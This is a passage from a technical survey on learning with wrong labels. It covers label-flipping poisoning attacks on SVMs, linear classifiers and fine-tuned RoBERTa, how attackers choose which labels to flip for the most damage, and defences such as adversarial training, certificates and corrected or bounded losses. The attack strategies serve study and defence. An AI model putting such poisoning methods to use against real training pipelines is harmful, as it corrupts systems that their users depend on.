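Diochnos gives an example in which an attacker does serious damage by changing a small share of the training labels. The inputs are long strings of zeros and ones, and the right label depends only on how many ones a string contains. A learner that minimizes training mistakes groups strings by their number of ones and predicts each group's most common training label. The attacker can reverse its predictions for groups that hold 10% of all strings by changing slightly more than half of the labels in those groups, which is slightly more than 5% of all labels.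 If 5% of the labels were instead flipped at random, the right label would keep its majority in every group of a large enough sample, and the learner would make almost no mistakes.

For a learner of this kind, the damage can't be much worse than that. Suppose the attacker changes a share b of the labels and one of the candidate classifiers is perfect. The perfect classifier then disagrees with a share b of all the labels, so the classifier the learner picks disagrees with at most b. The two can therefore differ on at most 2b of the training examples. Learners that minimise a loss have no such guarantee, as the three-point example will show.

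### What the attacker knows and wants

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker knows, can change and wants to achieve. In *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) assume an attacker who knows the training data and the learning algorithm completely. He can change at most L labels, all equally easy to change, and wants the trained model to make as many mistakes as possible on new inputs. Few real attackers know this much, but the assumption is useful for finding out how bad the damage can get.

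Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, study an attacker who knows only that the victim will train a linear classifier, not which loss or procedure they will use. The attacker wants to change a single prediction. In the paper's example, a loan applicant tampers with the training labels so that the model approves his loan. Such an attack may leave overall accuracy nearly unchanged, so the victim can't rely on a test set to reveal it.

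Both kinds of attacker need access to labels, which is easiest to get where a system learns from its users. Xiao and colleagues mention spam filters that learn from the messages users mark as spam, and an online detector of malicious PDF files that prompts users to check its results.

### A search with training inside it

The attacker's problem has two levels. Write y for the original labels, z for the changed ones and f(z) for the classifier that the victim gets by training on z. The attacker looks for

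the z that maximises the error of f(z) on correctly labelled data,

where f(z) minimises the training loss on z,

and z differs from y in at most L places.

The attacker has to train a classifier to evaluate each choice of flips exactly. With 200 training examples and 20 flips, there are about 1.6 × 10²⁷ choices, too many to try them all. Xiao and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large instance in reasonable time. They use four approximate searches, so the damage they report is a lower limit on what the best attack could do.

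### Random and chosen flips at equal budgets

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011) studied such attacks in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, and one of the four searches is adapted from theirs. The modified search generates several candidate sets of flips and keeps the one that turns the decision boundary furthest, whereas the original kept the one with the highest test error.

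Xiao and colleagues first tested the searches on two artificial two-dimensional datasets, one with a straight boundary between the classes and one with a curved one. They trained support vector machines on 200 examples, with 20 labels flipped, and measured the error on 800 clean examples. The last column of the table shows the most harmful result of the four searches.

| Boundary and kernel | No flips | Random flips | Chosen flips |
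|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, linear kernel | 2.3% | 5.5% | 10.0% |
| Straight, Gaussian kernel | 2.3% | 5.5% | 16.4% |
| Curved, linear kernel | 25.5% | 25.8% | 27.5% |
| Curved, Gaussian kernel | 2.5% | 5.9% | 21.8% |

The figures for random flips come from the most harmful of ten random draws. A typical draw would do less damage, so the gap between random and chosen flips is wider than the table shows. In the third row, the linear machine can't represent the curved boundary and is wrong on a quarter of the inputs even without an attack, so the attacker can add little error.

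The Gaussian kernel made the machines more vulnerable to chosen flips. Some theorists had recommended bounded kernels like this one as protection against corrupted data. Xiao and colleagues explain that such kernels don't protect against an attacker who changes only labels, and that a flexible boundary is easier to distort. Flexibility had the opposite effect on Long and Servedio's three points, where a flexible model resisted random flips that defeated a linear one. A flexible model can fit each region separately. Random flips leave the correct label in the majority in nearly every region, but an attacker can concentrate flips in a few regions and make the wrong label the majority there.

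The difference was also large on five real datasets with 500 training examples each. When 20% of the labels were wrong, the four searches raised the error to almost 50%, about the same as guessing between two equally common classes. The error barely reached 30% when the flipped examples were chosen at random, or when they were those nearest to the boundary or farthest from it.

### A flipped label far from the boundary

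All these machines minimise the hinge loss, so the results don't show whether logistic loss would have done better. The formulas give a partial answer. Take an example on which the classifier gives the true class a score of m, and flip its label. The table shows the force with which the example pushes the true class's score before and after the flip:

| Score m | Logistic, before → after | Hinge, before → after |
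|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.50 → −0.50 | +1 → −1 |
| 2 | +0.12 → −0.88 | 0 → −1 |
| 10 | +0.00005 → −0.99995 | 0 → −1 |

Flipping a label changes the derivative of the logistic loss with respect to the score by exactly 1 at every score. It changes the hinge loss's derivative by 2 inside the margin and by 1 beyond it. The hinge loss ignores correctly classified points beyond the margin only until their labels are flipped, so ignoring them offers no protection against flips. Far from the boundary, both losses on the flipped example grow linearly with the distance.

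In a linear classifier, the push on the weights is this force times the input, so a flipped label does more damage on an input with large coordinates. Take the three points of Long and Servedio with γ = 0.02, and suppose that the attacker flips labels only at the far point, (1, 0). Raising the first weight from the solution that misclassifies half of the data then costs the flipped share of the data and gains 0.6γ, so the hinge classifier stays at that solution if the flipped share exceeds 0.6γ, or 1.2%. The same calculation for logistic loss gives these thresholds:

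| Wrong labels needed to misclassify half of the data | Hinge | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips at all three points | 4.4% | 2.3% |
| All flips at the far point | 1.2% | 0.6% |

Choosing the position of the flipped labels cuts the number of flips needed by almost a factor of four with either loss. In a set of 10,000 examples, about 120 flips are enough against the hinge loss and about 60 against logistic loss. After 120 flips, a learner that minimizes the number of training mistakes would get at most 2.4% of the training examples wrong.

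Flipping the farthest examples also worked fairly well against the linear machines in the experiments on real data. It did little against those with a Gaussian kernel, where a flipped example mainly affects inputs close to it. On the artificial dataset with the curved boundary, it raised their error only from 2.5% to 2.9%.

### Whether cross-entropy keeps its advantage

Under symmetric noise, cross-entropy has a clear theoretical advantage over the Crammer-Singer loss when the true class has less than half of the labels but is still the most common. An attacker has no reason to create this situation. The attacker can reverse the answer on a group of clear-cut memos with the fewest flips by relabeling just over half of them "letter", so spreading the flips across nine different labels would waste some. With an unrestricted model, cross-entropy, Crammer-Singer and Weston-Watkins all fail at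 that same number of flips.

Gupta and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the same poisoned data using the hinge loss, the logistic loss and the modified Huber loss, a smoother relative of the hinge. They chose which labels to change separately for each loss, then trained a victim classifier with each of the three losses on each poisoned dataset, giving nine pairings. They were testing whether an attacker needs to know the victim's loss, rather than comparing how well the losses resist attack. On census data, the same number of flipped labels was most effective for all three losses. Flipping more than that sharply lowered overall accuracy without making the attacker's desired prediction more likely.

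A second experiment with poisoned labels seems to favour the hinge loss, but the two models it compared differ in more than the loss. In *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025) trained models to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. After an attack on 40% of the training labels, a support vector machine reached 85.8% accuracy, while RoBERTa, a pretrained language model fine-tuned on the same labels, ended at 77.2%. The support vector machine was trained on fixed features from a fine-tuned RoBERTa, whereas fine-tuning could adjust all of RoBERTa's parameters to fit the wrong labels. The attack also targeted the examples with the most influence on RoBERTa, which need not be the ones that most influence a support vector machine.

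On an artificial dataset of two interlocking half-moons, which model did better depended on how many labels were changed. With 20% changed, a neural network's final accuracy was 78.7%, against 77.1% for the support vector machine. With 25% changed, the support vector machine was ahead, at 71.7% against 64.7%. These results don't show whether cross-entropy tolerates deliberately chosen flips better or worse than the hinge loss, and cross-entropy's better record under random noise is not evidence either way.

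### When the hinge loss withstands an attacker

Talwar (2020), in *On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization*, proves that under certain conditions an attacker can flip a constant share of the labels, of his own choosing, with almost no effect on a linear classifier. The inputs have d dimensions and a length of at most 1. The main conditions are:

- some linear classifier separates the correctly labelled examples with a margin of at least C/√d, for a large enough constant C;
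- each class forms a roughly round cloud without heavy tails, such as a Gaussian one, or a mixture of a few such clouds.

The required margin shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. With 10,000 dimensions, it is C/100. In one version of the theorem, the margin must be somewhat larger, proportional to (log d)/√d, and the sample size only needs to be roughly proportional to d. The classifier's error rate on new inputs is then far smaller than the share of wrong labels.

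The proof weighs the pushes on the weights against each other. Suppose that the trained classifier gets some point wrong. If many correctly labelled examples have scores similar to that point's, they are also wrong or inside the margin, so each of them pushes with full force towards a better classifier. At the minimum of the loss all the pushes must cancel, so the flipped labels would have to supply an equal push in the opposite direction. This is impossible if

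(1 − b)·κ·margin·n > 2·S

Here b is the share of flipped labels among the n examples. κ is the smallest share of correctly labelled examples with scores similar to a given point's, taken over nearly all points and all weight directions. S is the strongest combined push that any group of flipped examples can produce.

If the attacker could also change the inputs, he could point them all in the same direction, and S would be as large as b·n. The tolerable share of corrupted examples would then be proportional to the margin, which is small. An attacker who can only change labels has to work with the inputs as they are. In a round cloud in many dimensions these point in nearly perpendicular directions, so their pushes mostly cancel and S is only about b·n/√d. With a margin of C/√d, the dimension drops out of the condition:

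b/(1 − b) < κ·C/2

If κ were 0.1 and C were 4, for example, the classifier would withstand flips of up to about one sixth of the labels.

The three points of Long and Servedio do not meet the theorem's conditions. Their margin is 0.02 in only two dimensions, and flipped labels at the far point all push in the same direction, so S equals b·n. With κ = 1/4, the inequality guarantees a correct classifier only when at most 0.25% of labels are flipped, and the hinge classifier fails at 1.2%. The artificial datasets of Xiao and colleagues also have only two dimensions, too few for the theorem to give a useful guarantee.

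Talwar reports a later result by Long and Servedio that, without assumptions about the shape of the data, no minimiser of a convex loss can guarantee an error below ε if the share of corrupted examples exceeds a constant times ε × margin. For an error of 5% and a margin of 0.02, that share is on the order of one label in a thousand. Talwar also cites a 2012 result by Ben-David and colleagues that the hinge loss comes close to this limit, so logistic loss can't do much better than it in the worst case.

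Talwar's theorem covers logistic loss only if the loss is modified to be flat for scores above 1. The proof requires correctly labelled examples beyond the margin to contribute zero gradient, and under ordinary logistic loss they always contribute a small one. The theorem therefore leaves open whether ordinary logistic loss has the same guarantee. Whether the result extends to the usual support vector machines with kernels is also an open question.

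### Training against an attacker

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov also proposed a defence. A support vector machine can compute its solution from a table that holds, for each pair of training examples, the product of their labels multiplied by their similarity. If each label is wrong independently with probability ρ, the expected product of the labels of two different examples is (1 − 2ρ)² times the true product, while the product of a label with itself is always 1. The defence trains the machine on these expected values. At ρ = 0.2 it multiplies all entries except those on the diagonal by 0.36, which penalises relying heavily on a few examples. The defence is limited by its assumption that labels are flipped at random, since an attacker chooses which ones to flip.

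Bal and colleagues instead simulate an attacker while training a support vector machine. In each round of their method, FLORAL, the attacker ranks the training examples by their influence on the current machine and flips the labels of a random selection of the most influential ones. The machine then takes a training step on the changed labels. Over many rounds, it learns not to depend much on any single label. If the training data were already poisoned, some of the flips restore the original labels. Bal and colleagues report that these flips corrected 25–35% of the poisoned labels.

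On the half-moons, the defence helped considerably. With 15% of the labels changed, final accuracy was 91.7% with FLORAL and 82.3% with an ordinary support vector machine. With 25% changed, it was 76.8% against 71.7%. The film reviews gave a different picture:

| Share of labels changed | FLORAL | Ordinary support vector machine | Fine-tuned RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.1% | 91.1% | 91.1% |
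| 10% | 90.4% | 90.4% | 90.3% |
| 25% | 89.0% | 88.9% | 86.1% |
| 40% | 86.4% | 85.8% | 77.2% |

FLORAL beats RoBERTa by nine points at the highest level, but an ordinary support vector machine on the same features achieves almost all of that gain. Simulating the attacker adds about half a point. If the RoBERTa that supplied the features had been fine-tuned on clean labels, both machines would have benefited indirectly from labels that a real victim doesn't have.

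Bal and colleagues acknowledge that the method may work less well against attacks other than the one it simulates, but it also held up against several published attacks, including two from Xiao and colleagues.

### Measuring how many flips a prediction can withstand

A defence that works against known attacks may fail against a better one. A more cautious approach is to count the label changes needed to reverse a given prediction. Gupta and colleagues define a dataset's robustness for one test input as the smallest number of label changes after which a linear classifier can fit all the training labels and give the test input the attacker's desired class. In a set of 1,404 handwritten zeros and fours, they found a zero for which two label changes were enough.

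They prove that finding this number is NP-complete, so they calculate bounds. For the upper bound, they add many copies of the test input with the desired label, train a linear classifier and count how many of the original labels it gets wrong. Changing those labels would make the classifier fit all the training data. For the lower bound, they split the data into small groups, solve the problem exactly in each and add up the results. Any classifier that gives the desired answer must make at least the minimum number of mistakes in every group, so the sum can't exceed the true number.

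Across 15 datasets, the average upper bound ranged from about 1% of the training labels for the handwritten digits to about 31% for a set of loan applications. The lower bounds were much weaker. On the census data, which has 80,136 training examples, the lower bound averaged 87 label changes and the upper bound averaged 2,542. The lower bound was zero for more than half of the test inputs there, and on several datasets the average lower bound was zero. One likely reason is that a linear classifier can usually fit any labels without a mistake when a group has fewer examples than dimensions.

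The measure doesn't depend on the loss or the victim's training procedure, so a high value doesn't guarantee that a trained classifier will withstand that many label changes. It counts the changes needed for a perfect fit, and a classifier that minimises a loss may change its prediction after far fewer. On a set of film-review sentences with 6,920 training examples, Gupta and colleagues' method changed 1,758 labels on average and got the desired prediction 99% of the time. A competing method by Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), which uses knowledge of the victim's model and loss, changed 67 labels and succeeded 61% of the time. For the lowest of Long and Servedio's three points, a classifier without a constant term needs half of all labels changed by this definition, but changing 1.2% is enough to reverse the hinge classifier's answer.

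A certificate gives such a guarantee, usually by changing how the classifier is trained. Gupta and colleagues point to several methods that do this, including *Deep Partition Aggregation* by Levine and Feizi (2020). It splits the training set into groups without looking at the labels, trains a classifier on each group and predicts the class with the most votes. Each changed label affects only one group, so it can change at most one vote. If 70 of 100 classifiers vote "memo" and 30 vote "letter", an attacker has to change 20 votes to produce a tie, so "memo" still wins after any 19 label changes. The guarantee holds for any loss, including cross-entropy and both multi-class hinge losses. Accuracy falls because each of the 100 classifiers learns from only 1% of the data.

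In *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2020) obtain certificates by randomly flipping labels on purpose. The prediction is the class the classifier outputs most often when trained on randomly flipped copies of the labels. Suppose the procedure flips each label with probability 0.4 and the classifier outputs "memo" in 95% of cases. An attacker who changes one label swaps the probabilities 0.4 and 0.6 for that label, which raises the chance of any outcome by a factor of at most 1.5. After five changes, the chance of another result is at most 0.05 × 1.5⁵ = 0.38, so "memo" is still the prediction. After six, the bound is 0.57 and the prediction is no longer guaranteed. Flipping more labels at random would reduce the effect of each change by the attacker, but would also weaken the signal the classifier learns from.

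Both certificates are conservative, since a prediction may survive many more label changes than they guarantee. An exact answer requires solving the attacker's two-level problem, which is NP-complete even for linear classifiers under Gupta and colleagues' definition. For a neural network, the inner level is a full training run, whose result has no simple formula. Gupta and colleagues leave extending their lower bound to non-linear classifiers for future work.

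## Losses corrected or reshaped for wrong labels

If you know roughly how the labels went wrong, you can build that knowledge into the loss. Otherwise, you can reshape the loss to reduce the influence of labels that the classifier scores as very unlikely. Most of these changes are possible for both cross-entropy and the hinge loss, but some work better with a loss that trains the classifier to estimate probabilities.

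### Forward correction

Corrections start from the noise matrix, the table described earlier with a row for every true class and a column for every label. Let T(j, k) be the probability that an example of true class j has the label k. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, pass the softmax probabilities through this matrix before taking the logarithm:

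forward-corrected cross-entropy = −log Σⱼ T(j, y)·p(j)

The sum is the probability of observing the label y if the network's probabilities for the true classes are right. Training therefore fits the noisy labels, while the softmax output describes the true classes. The matrix is not needed for predictions on new inputs.

In the earlier group of pages, 70% are memos, and 30% of those memos are mislabelled "letter". The label "memo" therefore has a frequency of 0.49, so ordinary cross-entropy leads to the prediction "letter". Forward correction multiplies the network's probability for "memo", p, by 0.7 before comparing it with the labels. The result matches 0.49 when p = 0.7, so the prediction is "memo".

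Patrini and colleagues prove that the minimiser is the same as on clean labels if the matrix is invertible and the network is flexible enough. The proof covers cross-entropy, squared error and other losses whose minimiser gives the class probabilities. The hinge loss has no direct counterpart because its scores don't give probabilities to pass through the matrix.

### Backward correction

Backward correction leaves the predictions alone and combines the losses under different labels so that their average over the noise equals the clean loss. It works for any loss. For two classes, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, give the formula

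corrected L(s, y) = [(1 − ρ(other))·L(s, y) − ρ(y)·L(s, other)] / [1 − ρ(y) − ρ(other)]

where "other" is the class that y is not, and ρ(y) is the share of class y's examples that carry the wrong label. With ρ(memo) = 0.3 and ρ(letter) = 0, the loss for the label "letter" stays as it was. For the label "memo" it becomes [L(s, memo) − 0.3·L(s, letter)]/0.7. At a score of 1 in favour of memo, the figures for logistic loss are these:

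| | Label "memo" | Label "letter" | Average for a true memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.313 | 1.313 | 0.613 |
| Corrected loss | −0.115 | 1.313 | 0.313 |

A true memo is labeled "memo" 70% of the time, and its corrected loss, averaged over the labels it could receive, equals the loss it would have with the correct label.

With more than two classes, the coefficients come from the inverse of the noise matrix. For ten classes and symmetric noise at ρ = 0.6, the corrected loss is

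3 × (loss under the observed label) − 0.2 × (sum of the losses under all ten labels)

This correction also fixes the Crammer-Singer loss. Without it, the scores that minimise the expected loss at this noise rate are equal for all ten classes. The corrected loss has the same average on noisy labels as the original loss has on clean ones, so minimising it puts the true class ahead by 1. With a known noise matrix and unlimited data, the one-half limit disappears. The two averages are equal for every classifier, so the result also holds for restricted models. On the three points of Long and Servedio, a linear classifier that minimises the expected corrected hinge loss gets all three right.

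Correction requires a larger sample because the factor of 3 above also magnifies the random variation in the labels. In the two-class bound of Natarajan and colleagues, the number of examples that suffices grows with the inverse square of 1 − ρ(y) − ρ(other), as it does for a learner that counts mistakes.

### Why the corrected hinge loss is not convex

The two logistic losses for a given score differ by exactly that score:

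log(1 + exp(s)) − log(1 + exp(−s)) = s

Subtracting a multiple of the other label's loss therefore only rescales the logistic loss and adds a straight line. After division by the denominator, the curvature is exactly what it was before. For a label t of +1 or −1, the result is

log(1 + exp(−t·s)) − ρ(t)·t·s / [1 − ρ(+1) − ρ(−1)]

which is convex. Natarajan and colleagues prove this for any convex loss whose curvature is the same under both labels, including squared error.

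The hinge loss has its kink at a score of +1 under a positive label and at −1 under a negative one. The subtraction turns the second kink upside down, and nothing cancels it. With the noise rates above, the corrected hinge loss for the label "memo" has these slopes:

| Score | Slope |
|---|---|
| Below −1 | −1.43 |
| From −1 to 1 | −1.86 |
| Above 1 | −0.43 |

The corrected hinge loss is not convex, because its slope drops at −1 and the slope of a convex function never decreases from left to right. But on a large sample the corrected total is close to the clean hinge loss, which is convex. Natarajan and colleagues show that minimising the largest convex function that lies below the corrected total gives a nearly optimal linear classifier, though that function is difficult to compute in general.

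Both corrected losses can also fall below zero without limit, because a network that fits every page separately can keep raising the scores of the pages labelled "memo", including any that are wrongly labelled. The forward-corrected loss cannot fall below zero, which may be one reason forward correction did better than backward correction in the experiments of Patrini and colleagues. They themselves stress that forward correction doesn't require inverting the matrix. If 45% of memos and letters swap labels, the inverse has entries of 5.5 and −4.5, so small errors become large ones. They suggest mixing the matrix with the identity matrix before inverting it, which in effect assumes less noise.

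### Weights for the hinge loss

Natarajan and colleagues offer a second method that suits the hinge loss better, which is to weight the examples by their label:

weight of "memo" labels = [1 + ρ(memo) − ρ(letter)]/2

weight of "letter" labels = [1 − ρ(memo) + ρ(letter)]/2

In the example the weights are 0.65 and 0.35. The 49% of pages labelled "memo" then count for 0.32 and the 51% labelled "letter" for 0.18, so the classifier predicts "memo". Positive weights keep any convex loss convex. Support vector machines with unequal costs for the two classes were already in use, and this result explains why they can withstand class-dependent noise. The user doesn't need to know the noise rates, because a single parameter sets both weights and can be chosen by validation.

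When both classes have the same noise rate, the weights are equal and the method changes nothing, so it doesn't help on Long and Servedio's three points.

### Estimating the matrix, and the cost of an error

Patrini and colleagues estimate the matrix from the noisy data alone. If a page is certainly a memo, the probabilities of its possible labels equal the memo row of the matrix. They therefore train a network without correction, pick for each class an example that almost certainly belongs to it, and use the network's softmax probabilities for that example as the class's row. This assumes that every class has such an example and that the network estimates the noisy label probabilities accurately.

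The second assumption fails once the network has memorised its labels. Li and colleagues trained a vision transformer on the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N. After two epochs, its predictions disagreed with 39.5% of the training labels, which is close to the true share of wrong labels. After 40 epochs, they disagreed with only 0.6%. A matrix estimated from the later model would show almost no noise, so the correction would barely change the loss.

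*Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* mentions two later estimators. One, by Yao and colleagues, splits the matrix into two that are easier to estimate, and the other learns the matrix together with the classifier. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, covers a method for noise that depends on the input, which a single matrix cannot describe.

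A simple case shows how much an error in the matrix costs. Suppose that 30% of true memos are labelled "letter" and no letters are labelled "memo", but the matrix contains another rate for the memos. With an unrestricted model and forward correction, the classifier calls a page a memo only if the true probability of "memo" exceeds the following cut-off:

| Rate in the matrix | Cut-off for predicting "memo" |
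|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 71% |
| 0.1 | 64% |
| 0.2 | 57% |
| 0.3 (correct) | 50% |
| 0.4 | 43% |

Underestimating the noise rate still corrects some of the errors, while overestimating it causes some letters to be classified as memos. Clear-cut pages are classified correctly in every row. Backward correction gives the same cut-offs, but an overestimate can do more harm. With an estimated rate of 0.4, the corrected logistic loss has no minimum on pages that are memos more than 86% of the time. Patrini and colleagues call the noise estimator the bottleneck of their method.

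### Losses between cross-entropy and MAE

Reshaped losses need no matrix. Most of them lie somewhere between cross-entropy, which learns quickly but also fits wrong labels, and MAE, which does neither. Generalised cross-entropy, proposed by Zhang and Sabuncu in 2018, is

[1 − p(y)^q]/q, with q between 0 and 1

Generalised cross-entropy is the loss (1 − p(y)^q)/q, where p(y) is the probability the network gives the label. At q = 1 it is mean absolute error (MAE). As q approaches 0, it approaches cross-entropy, −log p(y), because p(y)^q is approximately 1 + q·log p(y) for small q. Its force on the labelled class's score is p(y)^q times the cross-entropy force. When p(y) is 0.01, the upward force on that score is 0.99 with cross-entropy, 0.039 with generalised cross-entropy at q = 0.7, and 0.0099 with MAE.

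Symmetric cross-entropy is a weighted sum of cross-entropy and "reverse" cross-entropy, which swaps the roles of the label and the prediction. The swap requires the logarithm of zero, so a constant such as −4 replaces it. With −4, the reverse part equals 4·[1 − p(y)], which is a multiple of MAE. Despite its name, the sum is not a symmetric loss unless the weight on cross-entropy is zero. It is also unbounded, and a label to which the network assigns almost zero probability still exerts a force at least equal to the weight on cross-entropy.

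The corresponding repair for the hinge loss is to cap it. The two-class ramp loss is

min(2, max(0, 1 − t·s))

The ramp loss, which caps the hinge loss at 2, is symmetric because its values under the two labels always add up to 2. On Long and Servedio's three points with 10% noise, the weights (50, 0), which classify everything correctly, have an expected hinge loss of 1.43 but an expected ramp loss of only 0.20. The weights (1, 9.8), which misclassify half of the data, have an expected loss of 0.67 under both. With the cap, the correct weights therefore have the lower loss. But the ramp loss isn't convex, and it has no gradient on any example whose score is more than 1 on the wrong side of its label, so difficult examples with correct labels can lose their influence too.

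### Why ordinary gradient clipping does not help

Training software often clips gradients, shortening any gradient that exceeds a set length. *Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) shows that clipping doesn't generally protect against wrong labels, even though it limits the effect of each step.

For a linear classifier trained on one example at a time, with inputs of equal length, gradient clipping is equivalent to continuing the loss as a straight line wherever its slope would exceed the limit. With a limit of 0.5, logistic loss becomes straight for all scores on the wrong side of the label, so a mislabelled example there has a slope of 0.5 however far it is from the boundary. The changed loss is still convex, so Long and Servedio's theorem applies to it. This argument covers only clipping the slope of the loss. The inputs in Long and Servedio's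 construction differ greatly in length, so clipping the whole gradient would most reduce the influence of the point farthest from the origin, and might do better there.

Menon and colleagues' remedy is to clip only the logarithm and leave the softmax as it is. For a limit τ above 1, the loss is

−log p(y) if p(y) > 1/τ

−τ·p(y) + log τ + 1 otherwise

With τ = 10, the loss never exceeds 3.3, and a label with a probability of 0.01 produces a gradient of size 0.099 on its logit instead of 0.99. Menon and colleagues prove that this bounds the harm from symmetric noise, measured as the clean solution's excess loss on the noisy data. The bound is above zero, whereas for a symmetric loss it is zero.

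### A separate temperature for each example

Zhu and colleagues go further and adapt the shape of the loss to each example. In their temperature formula, a low temperature λ gives a loss close to Crammer-Singer and a high one a loss close to symmetric. The adaptive version updates an example's temperature each time the example comes up in training:

λ = max(0, λ₀ − D/a)

Here λ₀ and a are settings, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the softmax probabilities at the current temperature from the uniform distribution. As the network's predictions become more confident, D grows and the temperature falls. The settings in the main experiments kept the temperature between λ₀/2 and λ₀.

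In a small demonstration with artificial data, a mislabelled point got a temperature of 8.4 and a difficult but correctly labelled one got 0.001. However, the softmax probabilities in D depend on the label only through a small margin, so the method doesn't directly check whether the label contradicts the prediction. It can single out a wrong label only if that label has left the network undecided. If the network confidently recognises a mislabelled memo as a memo, the memo gets a low temperature and therefore a loss closer to the hinge.

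The gain over a fixed temperature was modest, at 0.16 points on 50 classes of WebVision.

### Why bounded losses learn slowly with many classes

Networks trained with MAE barely learned some of Zhu and colleagues' datasets, even without noise. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow explain why in *Enhancing Noise-Robust Losses for Large-Scale Noisy Data Learning* (2023). A new network gives each of K classes a probability of about 1/K. The MAE force on the labelled class is p(y)·[1 − p(y)], which starts at 0.09 with ten classes but only 0.001 with 1,000. The cross-entropy force starts at 0.9 or more in both cases. With many classes, correct labels start with probabilities as low as those of wrong labels. MAE responds very little to labels with such low probabilities, so the network barely starts to learn.

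Their solution is to add a constant ε to the labelled class's score during training, the opposite of a margin. They choose ε so that the labelled class starts with an average probability of about 0.15. This gives 0.5 for ten classes, 3.0 for 100 and 5.2 for 1,000. With 1,000 classes and equal scores, the shift raises the MAE force from 0.001 to about 0.13. These are their results on CIFAR-100 with a 34-layer network, with noise rates converted from redraw probabilities:

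| Loss | No noise | ρ = 0.40 | ρ = 0.59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 75.9% | 46.5% | 24.7% |
| MAE | 6.8% | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| MAE, shift of 1.5 | 74.8% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| MAE, shift of 3.0 | 76.5% | 44.2% | 26.5% |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 73.9% | 61.2% | 41.5% |

The shift turns MAE from useless into competitive, but with the calculated value of 3.0 it tolerates noise no better than cross-entropy. This is expected because the shifted loss is no longer symmetric. With ten classes and a shift of 0.5, its values over all labels add up to 8.45 when the scores are equal, but to about 9 when one class is far ahead. The shift speeds up learning but removes the guarantee that symmetry provided.

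On the full 1,000-class WebVision dataset, generalised cross-entropy with its usual setting reached 13.3% accuracy, compared with 62.6% for cross-entropy. Staats and colleagues calculated that q = 0.48 gives the same initial force with 1,000 classes as q = 0.7 does with 100. With settings recalculated this way, the loss reached 64.9%. MAE reached 62.7% when they gradually reduced the shift during training. A poor result for a bounded loss on many classes may therefore reflect its settings more than its tolerance of noise.

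### Benchmark results from 2026

*Symmetrization of Loss Functions* compares ten losses on CIFAR-10, with an eight-layer network, and on CIFAR-100, with a 34-layer one. Two of the losses are new. SGCE is generalised cross-entropy minus its average over all labels, which makes it symmetric. α-MAE is a weighted combination of MAE and the multi-class unhinged loss. ANL-CE, from 2023, is one of the strongest older competitors. These are the accuracies on clean test labels for CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs:

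| Loss, CIFAR-10 | No noise | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.8 | Class-dependent, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 93.5% | 69.7% | 51.9% | 32.6% | 75.4% |
| MAE | 88.8% | 84.3% | 77.3% | 47.9% | 58.7% |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 93.5% | 74.3% | 56.3% | 39.9% | 75.3% |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 93.0% | 87.9% | 79.8% | 22.4% | 76.3% |
| ANL-CE | 91.7% | 87.3% | 81.1% | 61.3% | 77.6% |
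| Unhinged | 93.0% | 86.2% | 76.6% | 50.5% | 76.6% |
| SGCE | 93.1% | 87.6% | 79.6% | 61.1% | 75.4% |
| α-MAE | 92.6% | 88.2% | 81.8% | 62.1% | 77.0% |

And for CIFAR-100:

| Loss, CIFAR-100 | No noise | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.8 | Class-dependent, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.3% | 47.8% | 29.0% | 14.7% | 45.5% |
| MAE | 16.7% | 7.3% | 3.8% | 2.4% | 5.6% |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 61.4% | 56.4% | 46.3% | 21.5% | 40.2% |
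| Symmetric cross-entropy | 76.4% | 48.4% | 30.6% | 11.7% | 44.9% |
| ANL-CE | 70.7% | 61.8% | 51.5% | 28.1% | 45.4% |
| Unhinged | 74.7% | 59.9% | 44.5% | 21.0% | 42.6% |
| SGCE | 74.6% | 63.5% | 50.3% | 31.6% | 41.1% |
| α-MAE | 74.0% | 65.9% | 56.4% | 29.9% | 42.0% |

The best reshaped losses beat cross-entropy by 17 to 30 points under symmetric noise. They are slightly worse on clean labels, and under heavy class-dependent noise they gain little on CIFAR-10 and nothing on CIFAR-100.

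That last result depends on the training schedule. In both tables, the learning rate falls gradually throughout training. In a second test on CIFAR-100, the rate stayed constant for 95% of training and then dropped to a tenth of its value. Under heavy class-dependent noise, cross-entropy then reached 49.1%, while the unhinged loss rose from 42.6% to 64.8% and α-MAE from 42.0% to 65.0%. Changing only the schedule made a larger difference here than the choice of loss did under the original schedule, possibly because large steps keep the network from fitting individual labels until late in training.

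The gain from a given loss also varies between papers. On CIFAR-10 at ρ = 0.36, Staats and colleagues found generalised cross-entropy 21 points ahead of cross-entropy, but the lead is less than five points in the first table above, at almost the same noise rate. The networks and settings differed. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions* tuned the weight decay of each loss at 80% symmetric noise and used the same value for all other columns, though that value may not suit clean labels or class-dependent noise.

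After training on 50 classes of WebVision, where the label noise is real, cross-entropy reached 58.6% accuracy on ImageNet validation images, generalised cross-entropy 56.6% and SGCE 69.5%. The adaptive-temperature loss of Zhu and colleagues had reached 70.8% in 2023 with the same type of network but different training settings. These results don't show how a capped or corrected hinge loss would perform.

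### Removing the wrong labels instead

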